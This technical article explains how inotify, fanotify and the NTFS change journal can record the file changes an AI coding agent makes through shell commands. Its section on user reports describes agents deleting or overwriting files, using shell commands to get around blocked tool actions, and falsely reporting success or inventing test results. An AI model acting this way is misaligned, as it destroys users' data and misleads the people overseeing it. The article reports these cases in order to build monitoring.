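# inotify, fanotify and the USN journal as records of the file changes an AI agent makes

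## Why an agent's shell commands need a separate record of file changes

A change feed is a stream of records in which an operating system reports changes to files or directories. Linux has two, inotify and fanotify. Windows has the change journal of its NTFS filesystem, which numbers its records by update sequence number (USN). Backup programs, search indexers and virus scanners have traditionally used change feeds. An AI coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session in its workspace, the directory tree where it works. A change feed is one way for the agent's user to learn which files those commands created, altered, moved or deleted.

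### Editing tools and the shell

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, distinguish two ways such an agent can reach files. The first is through the harness's built-in tools for reading, writing and searching. The second is through the shell tool, which passes a command line to the operating system's shell. The shell can start any program, including `rm`, `git`, `make` or a script the agent has just written.

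A call to an editing tool names the file, so the harness can save a copy before changing it. A call to the shell contains only a command string, which may not show which files will change. For example, `make clean` names no file. What it deletes depends on the Makefile and any scripts the Makefile runs, so the same command can have different effects in two directories.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has several tools that can change files. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, `Write` creates or overwrites files, `Edit` makes targeted changes to them, `NotebookEdit` alters the cells of Jupyter notebooks, and `Bash` executes shell commands. With `Bash`, the agent can run any command that its user could, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it. Each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and the `/rewind`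 command can return the files to their contents at that point.

According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints cover only edits made through the file tools, so rewinding does not undo changes made by a bash command. If the harness has captured no edits since the chosen point, the rewind menu omits the options for restoring code, even if a shell command has deleted many files since then. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software describes one exception. A rewind can undo a change made by `sed -i`, a command that edits a file in place, if `Write` or `Edit` also modified that file in the main conversation. This works because the harness saved an older copy of the file for its own edit.

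The checkpoints also miss other kinds of change. Rewinding does not undo the edits of most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and Claude Code normally does not capture changes that the user or another session makes. It also skips symbolic links and hard links. An older version of the guide, from December 2025, adds that rewinding does not undo creating, moving or deleting directories. The limit on shell commands also applies to a different coding agent, according to CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*.

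A shell command can also outlast the tool call that started it. Claude Code allows two minutes by default, and when a command exceeds its timeout, the harness moves it to the background, where it keeps running while the agent does other work. Someone who inspects the files when the tool call returns may therefore miss changes the command makes later.

### What users have reported

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm),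 49 as exploits (a demonstrated path of attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws without a demonstrated effect).

The researchers first assigned the finer labels to 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones on those 100. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined their definitions as they went.

Their figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Writes account for 44%, with agents overwriting source files with placeholder stubs, truncating files to zero bytes or replacing real data with generated data. Deletions account for 39%, and leaks of secrets, which don't change the files, account for 17%. Among the reports with a known recovery outcome, 40% describe unrecoverable harm (23% total data loss and 17% partial loss). Recovery was easy in 31%, for instance with `git checkout`, and took substantial effort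 in 29%.

The command line may reveal little about what happens to files. For example, Cowork, another Anthropic agent, copied a set of iCloud documents with `cp -a` and then removed the originals with `rm -rf`. The copies were zero-byte placeholders for documents whose contents were elsewhere, and 110 legal documents were gone. Copying files and then deleting the originals is a normal way to move them, and a list of file names in the new location would have looked complete.

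A user also cannot rely on the agent's own account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" directly after erasing a file. Among the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

These percentages describe published complaints, not the rate of damage per session, since nobody counted the sessions that went well. They probably understate harm that nobody noticed, and they do not separate damage done through the shell from damage done by editing tools. The closest figure is that in 77 of all 290 reports, the shell could be used to get around restrictions on built-in tools: `cat` where the harness had denied a read, a redirect where it had denied a write, `rm` where it had blocked deletion. In 52 reports, some of which may be among those 77, a filter on command strings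 failed because it checked the text of a command and not its effect. To forbid deletion, a filter would have to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other forms.

All of those forms end in a request to the operating system's kernel, which is the argument for recording changes there. Zhong and colleagues go further and build a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds changes back until the user accepts them. A change feed is lighter and works on the existing filesystem. However, a feed confined to the workspace would miss harm outside the project directory, which 42% of the reports involve.

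### Names, inodes and open files

The records in a change feed refer to parts of a filesystem that users seldom see. The tree below shows a workspace, `shop`, next to a directory of old price lists, with invented inode numbers.

```
/home/ana/
├── shop/                   inode 200  (workspace)
│   ├── app.py              inode 201
│   ├── notes.txt           inode 202
│   └── data/               inode 203
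│       └── prices.csv      inode 204
└── archive/                inode 210
    └── prices-2025.csv     inode 204
```

An inode is the filesystem's record of a file. It holds the file's size, owner, permissions, timestamps and number of links, and it points to the data, but it doesn't hold the file's name. Names are stored in directories, as entries that each connect a name to an inode. A path such as `/home/ana/shop/data/prices.csv` is a route through these entries, starting at the root. If an agent renames `data` to `input`, the path of the price list changes, but its inode and the `prices.csv` entry do not.

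Two entries in the tree, `shop/data/prices.csv` and `archive/prices-2025.csv`, are hard links to the same file, inode 204, and neither is the original. A program that writes to `archive/prices-2025.csv`, which is outside the workspace, therefore also changes the contents of `shop/data/prices.csv`.

Deletion also acts on names. According to the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*, the system call behind `rm` removes a name, and the file itself is deleted only when it has no links left and no process has it open. So `rm shop/data/prices.csv` destroys no data, because the file's second name remains, while `rm shop/notes.txt` destroys the file's data once no program has it open. Because an open file connects a process to an inode rather than to a name, a program that has opened `notes.txt` can go on reading and writing it after someone renames the file or removes its last name.

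Two common shell commands show why the distinction matters. `echo > shop/data/prices.csv` truncates inode 204 and writes an empty line into it, so the price list in the archive is lost as well. GNU `sed -i`, run on the same path, writes the edited text to a temporary file and then renames that file to `prices.csv`. The entry in `data` now points to a new inode, while the name in the archive still points to the old text. An observer who knows only that `prices.csv` changed cannot tell whether the archive still has the old price list.

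A filesystem is one set of inodes and directories, typically on one disk partition, and inode numbers are unique only within it. A mount attaches all or part of a filesystem at a point in the directory tree, and the same filesystem can have several mounts. If Ana runs the agent in a container, her directory `/home/ana/shop` may appear to the agent as `/workspace`, which is a second mount with the same inodes. In NTFS, a volume corresponds to a filesystem, a record in the volume's Master File Table corresponds to an inode, and a file reference number identifies the file or directory.

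### Records of events and records of state

Comparing a listing of the workspace from before a command with one from after it shows what differs between those two moments, but not what happened in between. If a command writes a file `tmp.key` into `shop`, sends it to a server and deletes it, both listings contain the same names. Linux man-pages' *INODE(7)* explains that creating or deleting a file changes the modification time of the directory that contains it. The new modification time of `shop` may therefore remain as a trace, but it does not identify the file.

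A change feed records events and can show that `tmp.key` appeared, that a program wrote to it and that it disappeared, but not what the file contained. According to Microsoft's *Change Journal Records*, the Windows journal logs that a file changed and why, such as a write, a truncation or a deletion, but doesn't hold enough information to reverse the change. *Keeping an Eye on Your NTFS Drives* (Cooperstein and Richter, 1999), which introduced the journal to Windows programmers, warns them not to expect a way to roll changes back. The system leaves out the changed data to keep the journal small.

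Programs therefore often combine the two. They take a baseline, which is a saved copy or listing from before the changes of interest, and then follow the feed. Microsoft's *File Systems*, written for Windows 2000, recommends scanning the volume once and reading the journal from then on, because the work then depends on how many files have changed and not on how many exist. This works only if the events are complete and the program interprets them correctly. Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)* advises programs that track files this way to check their stored state against the real filesystem and rebuild it when the two disagree. Rebuilding it requires a rescan, a fresh reading of the directory tree, which recovers the present state but not the events that the program missed.

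### Three feeds and four questions

The Windows change journal is the oldest of the three interfaces, introduced with Windows 2000 and NTFS 5.0. The system appends records to a hidden file on the volume as files and directories change, and a program can read them later even if it was not running at the time. inotify followed in Linux 2.6.13, in August 2005. It lets a program watch a file or directory and read events as they arrive. fanotify became available in Linux 2.6.37, in January 2011, and was intended for uses such as virus scanning. It can watch a file, a directory, a mount or a whole filesystem. According to Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)*, it did not report creations, deletions or moves until Linux 5.1, in 2019. Both Linux interfaces deliver events only to a program that has already requested them, so the program recording the changes must start watching before the agent's command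 starts.

For someone who wants to know what an agent did, the usefulness of each feed depends on four questions:

- What changed? A record may distinguish new contents from new permissions, or a truncation from an ordinary write, or it may report only that something modified the file.
- Under which name? The record may carry a path, a bare file name with a reference to its directory, or an identifier for the file alone. By the time anyone reads it, the name may belong to a different file.
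- By whose doing? The user's editor, a sync client and a build left running from an earlier session can all write to the workspace while the agent's command runs. The command itself may start dozens of short-lived processes.
- Is anything missing? Both Linux feeds queue events and by default discard those beyond a limit, and the Windows journal deletes its oldest records when it grows too large. An absence of records about `notes.txt` is evidence that nobody touched the file only if the feed covered it for the whole period and lost nothing.

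## Watching a workspace with inotify

inotify has no call that watches a whole directory tree. To follow Ana's workspace, a program must find every directory in it and ask the kernel to report events in each one. It doesn't need administrator rights for this, only read permission on each directory.

### Setting up the watches

The program first calls `inotify_init1`, which creates an inotify instance and returns a file descriptor for it. The instance holds a list of watches and one queue of events. The program then calls `inotify_add_watch` once per directory, giving a path and a mask, a set of bits that select the events to report. Each call returns a watch descriptor, a small integer that identifies the directory in later events. Finally, the program calls `read` on the file descriptor, and `read` waits until at least one event is available.

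```
fd = inotify_init1(IN_CLOEXEC)
inotify_add_watch(fd, "/home/ana/shop", mask)        returns 1
inotify_add_watch(fd, "/home/ana/shop/data", mask)   returns 2
read(fd, buffer, 4096)                               returns events
```

The program should add the watch for `shop` before listing its contents, so that a directory created during the walk produces an event. The walk can take a while in a large tree, so the agent's command may have to wait for it.

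Three flags are useful here. `IN_ONLYDIR` makes the call fail if the path isn't a directory, and `IN_DONT_FOLLOW` stops a symbolic link from leading the watcher out of the workspace. `IN_CLOEXEC` closes the file descriptor in any new program the process starts. Without it, a harness that runs shell commands could pass the descriptor to them. The kernel frees an instance only when every descriptor for it is closed, so a leftover background command could keep all the watches active.

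### What an event contains

Each `read` returns one or more event structures, one after another. Linux man-pages define five fields:

- `wd` is the watch descriptor, which identifies the watched directory. The program must keep its own table from watch descriptors to paths, and correct the table when someone renames a directory.
- `mask` holds bits for the kind of event.
- `cookie` is a number that links the two halves of a rename. It is 0 for every other event.
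- `len` is the length of the `name` field in bytes, including padding.
- `name` is the name of the affected file within the watched directory. It is absent when the event concerns the directory itself.

If the agent runs `rm notes.txt` in `shop`, the event has `wd` 1, the mask `IN_DELETE`, cookie 0 and the name `notes.txt`. The four fixed fields take 16 bytes, and the kernel pads the name to a multiple of 16, so `len` is 16 and the whole event takes 32 bytes. The structure has no field for a timestamp, a path, an inode number, or the process or user that deleted the file.

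Seven kinds of event matter for a record of changes:

| Event | What happened in the watched directory | Typical command |
|---|---|---|
| `IN_CREATE` | A new file, subdirectory, symbolic link or hard link appeared | `mkdir`, `ln` |
| `IN_MODIFY` | A program wrote to a file or changed its length | `echo x >> notes.txt` |
| `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | A program closed a file that it had opened for writing | the end of `cp` |
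| `IN_ATTRIB` | Permissions, owner, timestamps, extended attributes or link count changed | `chmod` |
| `IN_DELETE` | A name disappeared | `rm`, `rmdir` |
| `IN_MOVED_FROM` | A rename took a name away | `mv`, old name |
| `IN_MOVED_TO` | A rename added a name | `mv`, new name |

`IN_CLOSE_WRITE` is a better signal than `IN_MODIFY` for when to read or copy a file, because one long write can produce many `IN_MODIFY` events while the file is still incomplete. It does not prove that the contents changed, however, since a program can open a file for writing and write nothing.

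A program that requests too few kinds of event can miss an edit. When the agent runs `sed -i` on `prices.csv`, the watch on `data` reports roughly the following, leaving out attribute changes:

```
IN_CREATE       sedK3f9Qa
IN_MODIFY       sedK3f9Qa
IN_CLOSE_WRITE  sedK3f9Qa
IN_MOVED_FROM   sedK3f9Qa
IN_MOVED_TO     prices.csv
```

`prices.csv` has new contents, but no `IN_MODIFY` event includes its name. A watcher registered only for `IN_MODIFY` would record a temporary file but not `prices.csv`.

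The kernel can set other bits in the mask. `IN_ISDIR` marks an event about a directory, so `mkdir` produces `IN_CREATE` and `IN_ISDIR` together. `IN_DELETE_SELF` and `IN_MOVE_SELF` mean that the watched directory itself was deleted or moved, and `IN_IGNORED` means that its watch no longer exists. `IN_Q_OVERFLOW`, with a `wd` of -1, means that the queue was full and the kernel dropped events. inotify can also report reads, through `IN_OPEN` and `IN_ACCESS`. These events might help investigate a leaked secret, but a single build can open thousands of files and fill the queue.

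### What a directory watch covers

A watch on `shop` reports events on `shop` and on the files and directories directly inside it, but it does not report a write to `shop/data/prices.csv`. The kernel's source file for inotify, McCutchan and Love's *inotify_user.c*, shows why. Each watch attaches to a single inode, and a watch on a directory also carries a flag for events on its children. When a program writes to `prices.csv`, the kernel checks for watches only on the file and on `data`, the directory through which the program opened it.

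One watch per directory is therefore enough for ordinary files, however many the directory holds, but not for files with more than one hard link. If a command writes to the price list through its second name, `archive/prices-2025.csv`, the watch on `data` reports nothing. A watch on the file itself would report the write, because it covers activity through any of the file's names. A watcher can look for files with more than one link during its first walk and give each its own watch.

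Inotify also doesn't report writes made through a memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if it were part of the program's own memory. The program must still open the file for writing, so `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` arrives once it has closed and unmapped the file. On a network filesystem, inotify misses changes made from other machines, which matters if the agent runs on a server and the watcher runs on Ana's laptop. If someone mounts another filesystem on top of a watched directory, inotify reports neither the mount nor changes directly under the mount point.

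### Directories that appear while the agent works

Agents' commands often create directories and fill them at once: `git clone`, `npm install` and `tar -x` all do. The watcher can add a watch to a new directory only after it has read the event for its creation, and by then the command may have done much of its work there. Suppose a script creates `shop/build` and uses it straight away:

1. The script creates `build`. The kernel queues an `IN_CREATE` event for the watch on `shop`.
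2. The script writes `build/log.txt`, deletes it, and writes `build/app.zip`. The kernel queues nothing, because `build` has no watch.
3. The watcher reads the event from step 1 and adds a watch to `build`.
4. The script writes `build/readme.md`. The kernel queues events for the new watch.
5. The watcher lists `build` and finds `app.zip` and `readme.md`.
6. The watcher reads the events from step 4, about a file it already has on its list.

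The listing in step 5 is the remedy that the Linux man-pages recommend: add the watch, then scan the directory, and do the same for any subdirectories the scan finds. If the watcher scanned `build` before adding the watch, it would miss any file created in between.

This order can produce duplicates such as `readme.md`. They do little harm if the watcher keeps a table of known names and treats an `IN_CREATE` event for a known name as a confirmation. The watcher should also mark which entries came from a scan, since it has no record of how or exactly when those files appeared. Subdirectories can also turn up twice, once in a scan and once in an event. According to Linux man-pages' *inotify_add_watch(2)* (2026), adding a watch to an inode that the instance already watches returns the existing watch descriptor, so the watcher can recognise the repeat and the kernel does not report each event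 twice.

No scan can recover `log.txt`. The same gap would hide `tmp.key` from the earlier example if the command had made a directory for it and removed both afterwards. The watcher's attempt to add a watch would fail because the path would no longer exist, and the feed might contain only the directory's creation and deletion.

A directory that is renamed into the workspace needs the same treatment. If the agent unpacks an archive in `/tmp` and moves the result into `shop` on the same filesystem, the watcher receives only one `IN_MOVED_TO` event for the whole subtree. A directory renamed out of the workspace keeps its watch, so the watcher keeps receiving events from the new location until it removes the watch.

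Wingolog's *correct or inotify* concludes that a correct recursive watcher is impossible. The post is correct that the queue can overflow, and that a name in an event may refer to a different file, or to none, by the time the watcher looks. Its third argument, that a program cannot tell whether a file appeared before or after its directory was renamed, is mistaken because it assumes that each directory needs its own inotify instance. One instance can hold the watches for the whole tree, and its events form a single ordered queue.

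Helge Bahmann, a reader of the post, replied that inotify was meant to show a program what to rescan so that it could catch up with the state of a tree. For a history of activity, Bahmann recommended tracing processes instead of files. The new-directory race supports that view. Setting a watch before scanning gives a reliable list of what exists after the command, but only a partial history of the changes that produced it.

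### The three limits

The directory `/proc/sys/fs/inotify` contains three files that cap how much kernel memory inotify can use:

| File | What it limits | Default in the kernel source |
|---|---|---|
| `max_queued_events` | Unread events per instance | 16,384 |
| `max_user_instances` | Instances per user | 128 |
| `max_user_watches` | Watches per user, across all instances | 8,192 to 1,048,576, depending on memory |

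For a large workspace, the number of watches is usually the tightest of the three. From 2005 the default was 8,192, whatever the size of the machine. A patch by Long (2020), in *inotify: Increase default inotify.max_user_watches limit*, tied it to memory, and the Linux kernel's merge history places the change in version 5.11. The kernel now divides 1% of the machine's memory by the estimated cost of a watch, and keeps the result between 8,192 and 1,048,576:

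```
limit = (memory / 100) / cost per watch
cost per watch = size of inotify's own record + 2 × size of a generic inode
```

Long put the memory used by each watch at 1,284 bytes on a 64-bit test configuration. Most of this is for the inode of the watched directory, which the kernel must keep in memory as long as the watch exists. The formula counts a generic inode twice to allow for the fields that each filesystem adds. During the review of an earlier version of Long's patch, the kernel developer Amir Goldstein reported that a generic inode took 608 bytes on an Ubuntu 18.04 system, compared with 1,096 for ext4, 1,168 for Btrfs and 1,024 for XFS.

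At 1,284 bytes per watch, a machine with 8 GiB of memory defaults to about 66,900 watches and one with 16 GiB to about 133,800. Machines with about 128 GB or more get the maximum. These figures are slightly high because the kernel counts only the memory available after it starts.

A distribution or an installed package can replace the computed value. Tracker, GNOME's file indexer, set the limit on Ubuntu to 65,536, according to the Launchpad bug report *Tracker sets number of inotify watches to a ridiculously low number*. Reading `/proc/sys/fs/inotify/max_user_watches` is safer than relying on a documented default. An administrator can raise the limit with a command such as `sysctl fs.inotify.max_user_watches=524288`, which uses the value Long found recommended for the editor VS Code.

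### A budget for 60,000 directories

Suppose `shop` grows into a web project with 60,000 directories, 58,000 of them in `node_modules`, the folder where the package manager npm installs dependencies. The table uses Long's figure of 1,284 bytes per watch.

| What is under watch | Watches | Kernel memory | Machine memory at which the default limit suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by one program | 60,000 | 77 MB | 7.7 GB |
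| Everything, by the recorder and an editor | 120,000 | up to 154 MB | 15.4 GB |
| Everything except `node_modules`, by one program | 2,000 | 2.6 MB | any |

The memory itself is affordable on most development machines. The limit is a greater obstacle: with 65,536 watches, one program can cover the project, but a second cannot. (Two programs that watch the same directory share its inode in memory, so the true cost in the second row is lower than 154 MB.)

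Leaving out `node_modules` removes 97% of the watches, but anything the agent does there goes unrecorded. An agent might edit a library's code to make a failing test pass. Projects normally keep `node_modules` out of version control, so `git status` would not show the edit either, and the test would fail again after the next clean installation. Install scripts can also write to `node_modules`. If the agent moves a file from `node_modules` into the source tree, the watcher receives an `IN_MOVED_TO` event with no matching `IN_MOVED_FROM`, so the events don't show where the file came from.

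The watch on `shop` already reports when the whole `node_modules` folder is deleted or renamed. One more watch, on `node_modules`, reports most packages that appear or disappear, but not changes inside them. To find what these watches miss, the user can compare listings or checksums from before and after the command.

### When the watches run out

At the limit on watches, `inotify_add_watch` fails with the error `ENOSPC`, which programs commonly display as "No space left on device" even when the disk has free space. (A program that exceeds the limit on instances gets a different error, `EMFILE`.) Existing watches continue to report events, so a recorder that ignores the error will seem to work while some directories go unwatched. If the recorder reaches the limit during the agent's command, the unwatched directories are the ones the agent has just created. The recorder should report every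 directory it failed to watch along with the events.

When this error occurs, JetBrains' development tools fall back to scanning the directory tree repeatedly, according to JetBrains' *Inotify Watches Limit (Linux)*. In the AI code editor Windsurf, the language server exits just after starting, and autocomplete and the agent, Cascade, stop working, according to Windsurf's *Language Server Fails with 'No Space Left on Device' on Linux*.

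As Watchexec's *Linux inotify limits* points out, all the programs a user runs share the same allowance, so the recorder competes with the user's editor and often with the agent's own interface. A user of Cursor, another AI code editor, reported in the forum thread *Linux: extensionHost + fileWatcher exhaust inotify limit* that Cursor had taken about 65,532 of 65,536 watches for a workspace of four folders. Vite, a development server, then failed with `ENOSPC` when adding a watch on a `.gitignore` file. Excluding `node_modules`, build output and similar folders reduced the count to about 193. Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor watched each folder recursively and by default excluded only a few version-control paths. They also found that opening the Agents Window beside the editor roughly doubled the count, because the window kept its own watches on the same folder.

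Closing a project does not always release its watches. ZefengWang (2026), in *fileWatcher leaks 50k+ inotify watches after workspace close*, found that Cursor held 65,085 of the 65,394 watches in use, under a limit of 65,536. Cursor kept its watches after the user closed the folder and released them only when the Agents Window closed. VS Code released its watches immediately on the same machine and folder. Cursor has since shipped a fix.

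Such counts are possible because Linux lists the watches of each inotify instance under `/proc`. The following command prints the number for each open instance the user may inspect:

```
grep -c '^inotify' /proc/[0-9]*/fdinfo/* 2>/dev/null | grep -v ':0$'
```

If a process has inherited an instance from its parent, the same watches appear under both, so the sum can be too high.

### Two kernel bugs fixed in 2026

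`ENOSPC` sometimes appears even when programs hold few watches. Chang (2026), in *inotify: fix watch count leak*, traced one cause to how the kernel counts watches. When a program adds a watch, the kernel raises the user's count and then attaches the watch to the inode. If attaching it failed, the kernel discarded the watch without lowering the count. Enough of these failures could use up the user's whole allowance even if no watches were active.

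Chang posted a one-line correction on 24 February 2026, and the maintainer, Kara (2026), accepted it two days later. The CVE (2026) record, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, dates the bug to Linux 4.11. The fix is in Linux 7.1 and in updates to older series: 5.10.258, 5.15.209, 6.1.175, 6.6.140, 6.12.86, 6.18.27 and 7.0.4. On an affected kernel, `ENOSPC` with a total from `/proc` far below the limit points to this leak, although the kernel also returns that error when it cannot allocate another resource it needs. In the Cursor reports, by contrast, running programs held the watches.

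The other bug could make a working watch miss changes. For each inode, the kernel keeps a combined mask of the events that programs have requested. If two programs changed their requests for the same inode at the same time, the mask could lose a bit, and one program would stop receiving `IN_MODIFY` events without any error. The Linux kernel's change log lists a fix dated 5 August 2026.

On kernels without that fix, a recorder can reduce the risk by requesting all the events it needs when it first adds a watch. When it adds the watch again after a scan, the kernel by default replaces the watch's mask and briefly sets it to zero in the process. With the flag `IN_MASK_ADD`, the kernel adds the requested events to the existing mask without setting it to zero.

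## Watching a whole mount or filesystem with fanotify

A single fanotify request, called a mark, can cover all 60,000 directories of Ana's project, including those the agent has not created yet. A program first calls `fanotify_init`, which creates a notification group and returns a file descriptor for it. Like an inotify instance, the group holds a list of marks and one queue of events. The program then adds marks with `fanotify_mark` and reads events from the file descriptor.

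Linux man-pages' *fanotify_mark(2)* describes three scopes for a mark on files:

- An inode mark covers one file or directory. With the flag `FAN_EVENT_ON_CHILD`, a mark on a directory also covers the files directly inside it, much as an inotify watch does.
- A mount mark, set with `FAN_MARK_MOUNT`, covers everything that programs reach through one mount.
- A filesystem mark, set with `FAN_MARK_FILESYSTEM`, covers everything on the filesystem, whichever mount a program uses.

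### Why a mount mark is not enough

A mount mark looks like the natural choice for a directory tree, but the kernel accepts it only for opens, reads, writes and closes. If the program also asks for creations, deletions, moves or attribute changes, `fanotify_mark` fails with the error `EINVAL`. A full change feed therefore needs a filesystem mark. The table compares what the two can report about commands run in `shop`:

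| Command | Mount mark | Filesystem mark |
|---|---|---|
| `echo x >> notes.txt` | A write and a close | A write and a close |
| `mkdir build` | Nothing | A creation |
| `chmod 600 notes.txt` | Nothing | An attribute change |
| `mv notes.txt old.txt` | Nothing | A rename |
| `rm notes.txt` | Nothing | A deletion |
| `sed -i` on `data/prices.csv` | Writes to the temporary file | The same writes, and the rename to `prices.csv` |

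The refusal comes from how the kernel raises these events. When a program writes to an open file, the kernel has a record of the mount the program opened it through. A deletion event carries the directory and the name but no mount, so the kernel cannot match it to mount marks. In *fanotify* (2021), Goldstein proposed allowing creation events on mount marks and thought that deletions, moves and attribute changes might follow.

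The rule still holds in Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October 2026, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). A patch series that Goldstein had posted by May 2026 reorganises the surrounding code but keeps the rule. The Linux kernel's log of changes to the notification code, *kernel/linux.git/fs/notify, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026), has no later commit that lifts it. Linux 7.4 was still in testing on 8 November, when Torvalds announced its second release candidate in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026). A program can test any kernel by requesting `FAN_CREATE` on a mount mark and checking for `EINVAL`.

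### A working configuration

Two calls are enough to start recording:

```
fd = fanotify_init(FAN_CLASS_NOTIF | FAN_CLOEXEC |
                   FAN_REPORT_DFID_NAME_TARGET, 0)

fanotify_mark(fd, FAN_MARK_ADD | FAN_MARK_FILESYSTEM,
              FAN_CREATE | FAN_DELETE | FAN_RENAME |
              FAN_MODIFY | FAN_CLOSE_WRITE | FAN_ATTRIB | FAN_ONDIR,
              AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/shop")
```

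The path in the second call only selects a filesystem. If `shop` is on the same partition as the rest of `/home`, the mark covers all of `/home`.

Most event names match inotify's, with `FAN_` in place of `IN_`. `FAN_RENAME` reports a rename as a single event with the old and new names. Without `FAN_ONDIR`, the group would receive no event when a command makes or removes a subdirectory. Until recently, `FAN_ATTRIB` did not report changes to a file's inode flags made with `chattr`, such as making the file immutable. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'fsnotify_for_v6.19-rc2'* brought in a fix that makes the kernel send an event for these changes.

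The long flag in the first call is shorthand for four others, which Linux man-pages' *fanotify_init(2)* explains:

- `FAN_REPORT_FID` makes events identify files by file handle, an opaque identifier that stays valid when the file is renamed. By default, an event instead contains an open file descriptor for the file.
- `FAN_REPORT_DIR_FID` adds the handle of the parent directory.
- `FAN_REPORT_NAME` adds the name of the entry within that directory.
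- `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID` adds the handle of the file or subdirectory that a command created, deleted or renamed. Without this flag, such an event identifies only the directory and the name.

An event begins with a fixed structure of 24 bytes, which includes the event's total length, its mask and, for a privileged listener, the number of the process responsible. Information records follow. If the agent runs `rm notes.txt`, the event contains:

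```
mask       FAN_DELETE
record 1   directory: handle of inode 200, name "notes.txt"
record 2   target:    handle of inode 201
```

The kernel does not guarantee the order of the records, so a program must check the type in each record's header.

The target's handle lets a recorder identify a file written through another hard link, a case inotify can miss. Suppose a command writes to the price list through its second name, `archive/prices-2025.csv`. A filesystem mark reports the write with the handle of `archive`, the name `prices-2025.csv` and the handle of inode 204. A recorder that stored the handle of every file in the workspace beforehand can recognise the file as `shop/data/prices.csv`. A recorder that kept only events whose path begins with `/home/ana/shop` would miss this write.

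According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel may merge consecutive events if they concern the same object and come from the same process. If a script creates `tmp.key`, writes to it and deletes it, the feed may contain one event whose mask has the bits for all three actions but doesn't show their order.

Events with names vary in length, so the program should read them into a large buffer. The Linux man-pages give 4,096 bytes as an example. Some programs instead use the `FIONREAD` request to get the number of bytes waiting. On older kernels, that number includes only the fixed part of each event, so a read with a buffer of that size can fail with `EINVAL`. The Linux kernel log dates the fix to 31 July 2026.

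fanotify shares two blind spots with inotify. It does not report writes made through a memory mapping, or changes that other machines make on a network filesystem.

### From a file handle to a path

A handle is useful for comparing files, but a person who reads the record needs paths. An example program in the Linux man-pages converts a directory's handle in three steps:

1. Before reading events, it opens a directory on the marked filesystem.
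2. It passes that descriptor and the handle from the event to `open_by_handle_at`, which returns a descriptor for the directory that the handle identifies.
3. It reads the symbolic link `/proc/self/fd/N`, where `N` is the new descriptor. The link contains the directory's path.

For the deletion above, step 3 gives `/home/ana/shop`, and adding the name from the event gives `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt`.

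This path shows where the directory is when the recorder looks it up, not where it was at the time of the event. If a command edits `data/prices.csv` and then renames `data` to `input`, a recorder that looks up the path after the rename will log the edit under `input/prices.csv`. If the command has deleted the directory, `open_by_handle_at` fails with the error `ESTALE` and the recorder gets no path.

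A table that maps directory handles to paths avoids both problems. The recorder fills the table while it lists the workspace before the command, then updates it from the feed. When a script runs `mkdir build` in `shop`, the event contains the handle of `shop`, the name `build` and the handle of the new directory, so the recorder can add `shop/build` immediately. It handles renames the same way. It helps to read the events in order and look up each path as it was at the time of the event.

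The table also provides names for files that inotify could not report, such as the short-lived `build/log.txt` in the earlier example. A filesystem mark covers `build` as soon as the directory appears, so the feed contains both the creation and deletion of `log.txt`. Both events identify `build` by a handle that stays in the table even if the script later removes the directory. According to Linux man-pages, mount and filesystem marks avoid inotify's race over new directories, but inode marks do not.

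### Which kernel has which part

fanotify became useful as a change feed in stages:

| Linux version | What it added | Also in |
|---|---|---|
| 4.20 | Filesystem marks | |
| 5.1 | File handles in events; creations, deletions, moves and attribute changes | |
| 5.9 | The parent directory's handle and the entry's name | |
| 5.13 | Limited use without administrator rights | 5.10.220 |
| 5.17 | The target's handle; the single rename event | 5.15.154, 5.10.220 |
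| 5.19 | Evictable marks | 5.15.154, 5.10.220 |
| 6.0 | The newer form of ignore mark, `FAN_MARK_IGNORE` | 5.15.154, 5.10.220 |
| 6.16 | Filesystem and mount marks inside a user namespace | |

The configuration above needs Linux 5.17 or one of the two older series with the additions. On kernels between 5.9 and 5.17, a recorder can leave out `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID` and request `FAN_MOVED_FROM` and `FAN_MOVED_TO` instead of `FAN_RENAME`. It still gets names and directories, but a creation event doesn't include the new directory's handle, so the recorder must look it up before the directory is moved or deleted.

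Because some features were also added to older kernel series, a kernel's version number does not reliably show what it supports. `fanotify_init` returns `EINVAL` for a flag it does not support, so a recorder can try the full set of flags and fall back to a smaller set if the call fails.

### Who may set a filesystem mark

Linux divides administrator powers into capabilities, which a process can hold separately. A fanotify listener normally needs the broadest capability, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, to mark a mount or filesystem. It also needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to remove the limits on the queue and the number of marks, and to receive permission events, which let it approve or refuse a file access.

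Until Linux 5.13, even `fanotify_init` required this capability. That release opened the interface to ordinary users with restrictions (Goldstein, 2021, *fanotify*). They may set only inode marks, must use file handles and cannot see which other process caused an event. Goldstein describes the result as similar to inotify. Unprivileged fanotify needs one mark per directory, so the budget from the previous section applies, with a separate per-user limit in `/proc/sys/fs/fanotify/max_user_marks`. Its main advantage over inotify is its use of file handles.

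Such a listener may also lack the privilege to call `open_by_handle_at`. To work around this, Goldstein suggests that the listener open each directory before watching starts and store the directory's handle with the open descriptor. When an event arrives, the listener finds the descriptor by the handle and uses it with the entry's name to query the file.

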